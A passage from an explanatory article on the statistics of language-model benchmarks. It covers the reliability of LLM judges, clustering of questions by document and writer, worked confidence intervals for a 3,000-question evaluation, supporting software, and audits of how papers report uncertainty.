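| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions and three repeats. A reliability of 0.8 is a conventional minimum. In Anand's main result, which uses the six current judges, a single judge can reach that minimum on every set except MT-Bench. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain because they rest on 17 questions.

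The ceiling also depends on the judge's task. Anand replaced the general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1–10 scale and include reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Comparing an answer with a key is a narrower task still, so a judge grading answers to generated factual questions probably has an even higher ceiling, though Anand didn't measure it.

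Asking a judge which of two answers is better nearly removes the ceiling. Anand compared each of 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, using four judges and presenting the answers in both orders. The one-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000 (11 of the systems had complete data). But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points, so an evaluator has to run both orders. The result is also a win rate against a particular opponent, which can't replace an accuracy score such as 71%.

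The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and grade all the answers, including their own. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge but came last when the five judges' scores were averaged. On MindEval, a test of mental health support with more specific grading criteria, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order.

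### More ratings or more judges

Having the same judge grade an answer again adds little information, because a judge that grades an answer wrongly once will usually do so again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models each decide ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt.

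The design effect implies that ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones. Even an unlimited number would have been equivalent to at most 2 independent ratings on this set and 3.13 on a harder one. A standard error that treats the ten ratings as independent would typically be 2.7 times too small. Taking a majority vote removes the judge's occasional errors but leaves the ones it makes consistently. When shown the reference answer, the five judges with at least 8 billion parameters gave wrong ratings about 5% to 9% of the time.

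Anand also found that repeat ratings were a poor use of a fixed number of calls to judges. With 120 calls, the error on MT-Bench was smallest with 30 questions, four judges and one rating each. With 360 calls, it was smallest with 60 questions, six judges and one rating each. Repeats can also give false reassurance. In Anand's first attempt, the service that passed requests to the judges returned a stored copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

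An evaluation can use several judges without collecting more ratings. Zhu and colleagues divided the ratings among five judges in rotation, so that each graded an equal share. In simulated evaluations with five ratings per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about which model was best 51% of the time, compared with 20% for the rotation. Rotation cancels the judges' average differences from one another, but not errors that all of them share.

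Agreement among judges is therefore not evidence that they are right. Anand tested this on SummEval, a collection of article summaries that human experts had graded. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

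## A full error calculation for a 3,000-question evaluation

An invented evaluation shows how the separate errors combine. Five language models each write 600 hard four-option questions about canal history, 20 from each of 30 documents, and no two writers share a document. The tested model wrote none of the questions. It answers each one once and gets 930 of the 3,000 right, or 31%, where guessing would give 25%. All the answer keys are correct. (If 12% were wrong, the score of a model this close to guessing would be only about one point too low.)

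| Question-writer | Right answers out of 600 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 144 | 24.0% |
| B | 165 | 27.5% |
| C | 189 | 31.5% |
| D | 204 | 34.0% |
| E | 228 | 38.0% |

### Three standard errors for one score

If all 3,000 questions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.31 × 0.69 / 3,000), or 0.84 points. The score would then be about seven standard errors above chance.

But each document supplied 20 questions. If ρ is 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.15 = 3.85, so the 3,000 questions give about as much precision as 780 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.84 × √3.85 = 1.66 points, which puts the score 3.6 standard errors above chance.

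Accuracy also varies between question-writers. If the standard deviation between writers, τ, is 4 points, the standard error for writers in general is √(4²/5 + 1.66²) = 2.44 points. With five writers the multiplier is 2.78, which gives a margin of ±6.8 points. The table of scores gives the same standard error without ρ or τ. The five accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and dividing by √5 gives 2.44.

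| What the interval covers | Standard error | 95% interval | Above 25%? | Above 28%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, if all were independent | 0.84 | 29.3% to 32.7% | Yes | Yes |
| New documents, same five writers | 1.66 | 27.8% to 34.2% | Yes | No |
| New writers of the same kind | 2.44 | 24.2% to 37.8% | No | No |

The evidence supports the claim that the model isn't guessing blindly at every step of the calculation. A blind guesser's successes are independent across questions, even when the questions share a document or writer, so neither correction applies, and it would almost never reach 31%. The evidence also supports the claim that the model would beat 25% on new documents from these five writers. It is too weak to support the claim that the model beats 25% on questions from competent writers in general, for which p is 0.07.

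The last column matters if a question-blind method scores 28% on the same questions, which puts the model 3 points ahead. That lead is 3.6 standard errors if the questions are treated as independent, but only 1.8 after the correction for documents. The evaluator can then no longer say that the model uses anything beyond cues in the options, even for these five writers.

This comparison treats the 28% as exact, although it comes from the same 3,000 questions and has its own error. A paired test, clustered by document, would account for that error. If the two methods' successes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points, and the evidence for the model's lead would be even weaker. If both methods mostly succeed on the same questions, the standard error could fall well below 1.66 points, and the lead might be significant.

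### If the tested model wrote a fifth of the questions

Suppose writer E is the tested model and gains 10 points on its own questions. Without the gain, it would score 28% on them and 29% overall, so the reported 31% is 2 points too high. The interval for these writers' questions, centered on 29%, runs from 25.8% to 32.2%, which barely excludes chance.

An evaluator needs other models' scores on the same questions to detect this gain. Without them, the evaluator can leave out E's questions. The remaining four sets average 29.25%, with a margin of ±7.0 points for writers in general. This margin is wider than before, even though the four scores are closer together, because the multiplier for four writers is larger, at 3.18.

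### More questions or more writers

Back in the original case, with five outside writers, the evaluator wants a narrower interval for writers in general. These are the expected margins if ρ is 0.15, τ is 4 points and accuracy stays at 31%:

| Plan | Questions | Documents | Writers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 150 | 5 | ±6.8 points |
| More questions from the same documents | 30,000 | 150 | 5 | ±6.5 |
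| One question per document | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5 | ±5.5 |
| More questions and documents | 30,000 | 1,500 | 5 | ±5.2 |
| No limit on either | No limit | No limit | 5 | ±5.0 |
| More writers | 3,000 | 150 | 15 | ±4.2 |
| More writers, 600 questions each | 9,000 | 450 | 15 | ±3.0 |

Fifteen writers producing 3,000 questions in total give a smaller margin of error than five writers could with any number of questions. The fifteen could match the original ±6.8 with fewer than 1,000 questions. About half of the improvement from ±6.8 to ±4.2 comes from averaging over more writers, and the rest comes from the multiplier falling from 2.78 to 2.14.

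The plans also differ in power. If the model's true average over writers is 31%, the original design would have a little less than a one-in-two chance of showing that the model beats 25%. Using ten times as many questions and documents would raise that chance to about two thirds, and using fifteen writers would raise it to about four fifths.

But the evaluator has to find ten more models that write acceptable questions. If several are versions of the same model, the ten count as fewer than ten.

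More questions are the better purchase when writers differ little or when questions from one document are very alike. In each cell below, the first margin is for five writers with ten times the questions and documents, and the second is for fifteen writers with the original 3,000 questions:

| Standard deviation between writers (τ) | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.15 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | ±1.6 or ±2.6 | ±1.9 or ±3.6 | ±2.7 or ±5.9 |
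| 2 points | ±2.7 or ±2.8 | ±2.9 or ±3.7 | ±3.5 or ±6.0 |
| 4 points | ±5.1 or ±3.4 | ±5.2 or ±4.2 | ±5.5 or ±6.3 |
| 8 points | ±10.0 or ±5.1 | ±10.0 or ±5.7 | ±10.2 or ±7.4 |

The two plans are equally good when τ is about 2.1 points at the lowest ρ, 2.9 at the middle one and 4.8 at the highest. This comparison favours the plan with more questions, because that plan needs ten times as many. For a claim about these five writers only, τ does not enter the calculation, and ten times the questions and documents would cut the margin from ±3.2 to ±1.0.

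Messing found examples of both situations, with prompts and judges in place of question-writers. On the exam benchmark MMLU, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and differences involving prompt wording made up only 2.7%, so it was better to add questions first. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark that language models grade, terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination that Messing tried would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

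### What a pilot can estimate

An evaluator needs rough values of ρ and τ to choose a plan, and can get them from a small pilot run.

To estimate ρ, the evaluator takes several questions from each document and compares the spread of document scores with the spread expected if questions were independent. In the invented case, a document's score on 20 questions would have a standard deviation of √(0.31 × 0.69 / 20), or 10.3 points, under independence. If the measured standard deviation is 20.3 points, the design effect is (20.3/10.3)², or about 3.85, and ρ is (3.85 − 1)/19 = 0.15. The evaluator has to estimate ρ separately for each writer and average the results, because differences between writers would otherwise inflate it.

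Qiu tested how large such a pilot must be. On the templated maths problems of GSM-Symbolic, pilots using six original questions predicted the extra scatter with errors from −38% to +20%. With 15 to 24 original questions, the errors stayed between −12% and +16%. Qiu recommends using several problems from each of at least 15 sources, none of which should reappear in the main evaluation.

Results from earlier systems can replace a pilot. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the scatter for a typical new system, usually to within about 13%. Because ρ also varies with the tested model, Qiu advises estimating it again from the new results.

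The between-writer variance is much harder to estimate. In the invented case, each writer's score has a standard error of 3.7 points from its own documents and questions. Subtracting that error's variance from the variance of the observed scores gives a between-writer standard deviation of τ = √(5.47² − 3.7²), or about 4 points. An approximate 95% interval for τ runs from zero to 15 points, so the five scores don't establish that the writers differ.

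A pilot that estimated τ precisely enough would need more questions than the evaluation itself. With 20 writers and 300 questions each, every question from its own document, the pilot would use 6,000 questions, and a true τ of 4 points would typically produce estimates between about 3 and 5. Qiu ran into the same problem on a smaller scale. The pilot for GSM-Symbolic used 2,560 model calls, while a 100-problem evaluation used only 1,600, so the pilot is worthwhile only if its results serve many evaluations. For τ, it makes more sense to use as many writers as possible in the evaluation itself and compute the interval from their scores. The next evaluation can then start from that estimate of τ.

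### Software for the calculation

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that covers the first two rows of the table of intervals. The library takes a file with one row per question and model, and can also read the output of two widely used evaluation programs directly. It computes Wilson intervals, tests the difference between two models on the same questions, corrects for multiple comparisons, and estimates how many questions a comparison needs. For clustered questions, it resamples whole clusters.

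As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, though each would be significant on its own by the ordinary formula.

The library resamples only one level of cluster at a time. Clustering by document would give roughly the 27.8% to 34.2% interval above. Clustering by the five writers would give roughly 27% to 35%, which wrongly excludes chance because five clusters are too few to resample. Chandrahas also does not describe a correction for wrong answer keys or for a model's advantage on questions it wrote.

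A second possible mistake is to enter the ρ for documents into the function that estimates sample size. The function takes a correlation that is also called ρ, but this one is the share of questions on which two models succeed or fail together. Entering the ρ for documents would probably lower the estimate of how many questions are required, even though clustering raises the number.

A newer package, evalstats, fills one of these gaps. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how it uses prediction-powered inference to correct intervals and significance tests for a judge's errors. In one demonstration with real essays, a panel of six judges agreed well with human graders, yet the uncorrected scores showed a highly significant difference between essay topics (p = 0.0002). Neither the human grades nor the corrected analysis showed this difference. Arawjo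 also advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. But evalstats can't treat question-writers as a sample either. A type of regression called a mixed model could do so, but Arawjo leaves corrections for mixed models to future work.

General statistical software can already fit such models, but without the judge correction. Messing used the lme4 package for the programming language R, and an evaluator could use it to include one random term for the writer and another for the document. With five writers, the multiplier must still be 2.78. For a single score and equal numbers of questions, a spreadsheet is enough because the last interval needs only the average and standard deviation of five numbers.

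### What a report has to disclose

How much of this a reader can repeat depends on what the evaluator publishes:

| The evaluator publishes | A reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and number of questions | The ±1.7 margin, which assumes independence |
| The clustered standard error, or ρ and the number of questions per document | The ±3.2 margin for these writers |
| Accuracy for each question-writer | The ±6.8 margin for writers in general |
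| The question-blind score | Whether the lead over cues in the options is significant |
| Which models wrote questions, and every model's score on each writer's set | Whether a model gains on its own questions |
| Results of a hand check on a random sample of keys | How far wrong keys shift the score |

The third row requires five numbers and changes the conclusion. A file listing the writer, document, tested model and score for every answer would provide most of the information in the table. The evaluator should also report each writer's exact version, the prompt and the filter, because these determine which questions the score describes.

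Such disclosure is far from standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that was open for comment until March 2026, says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

Anand measured the state of reporting in an audit of papers from 2024 to 2026. From a list of 628, Anand sampled 320, and 227 turned out to compare systems using a language model as judge. A model coded the papers and had to quote its evidence:

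| Disclosure | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge | 91.2% |
| Gives the number of questions or other items | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Gives the judge's exact version | 38.8% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |

The caption of Anand's table gives the number of papers as 92, but the percentages work out to whole numbers of papers only if the total is 227. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with 88% of those answers. The disclosure rates for uncertainty and exact versions are the least certain, since the human coder found more disclosure there than the model did.

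The audit covers evaluations with judges, so its rates are only a rough guide to multiple-choice sets. The published rates cover only the first row of the table above and a few details about the judge, not who wrote the questions or how many documents the questions came from.

Only 64.3% of the papers report both the judge and the number of items, the minimum needed to estimate how small a difference the evaluation could detect. Anand also found that 40% of 35 improvements from papers that reported both exceeded a common noise threshold, compared with 24% of 25 improvements from the other papers. With so few papers, chance could easily produce that gap.

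An interval doesn't help much if the reader can't tell what it covers. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. By those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models are clearly separated. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for new tasks and for the different programs the models can work through, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.
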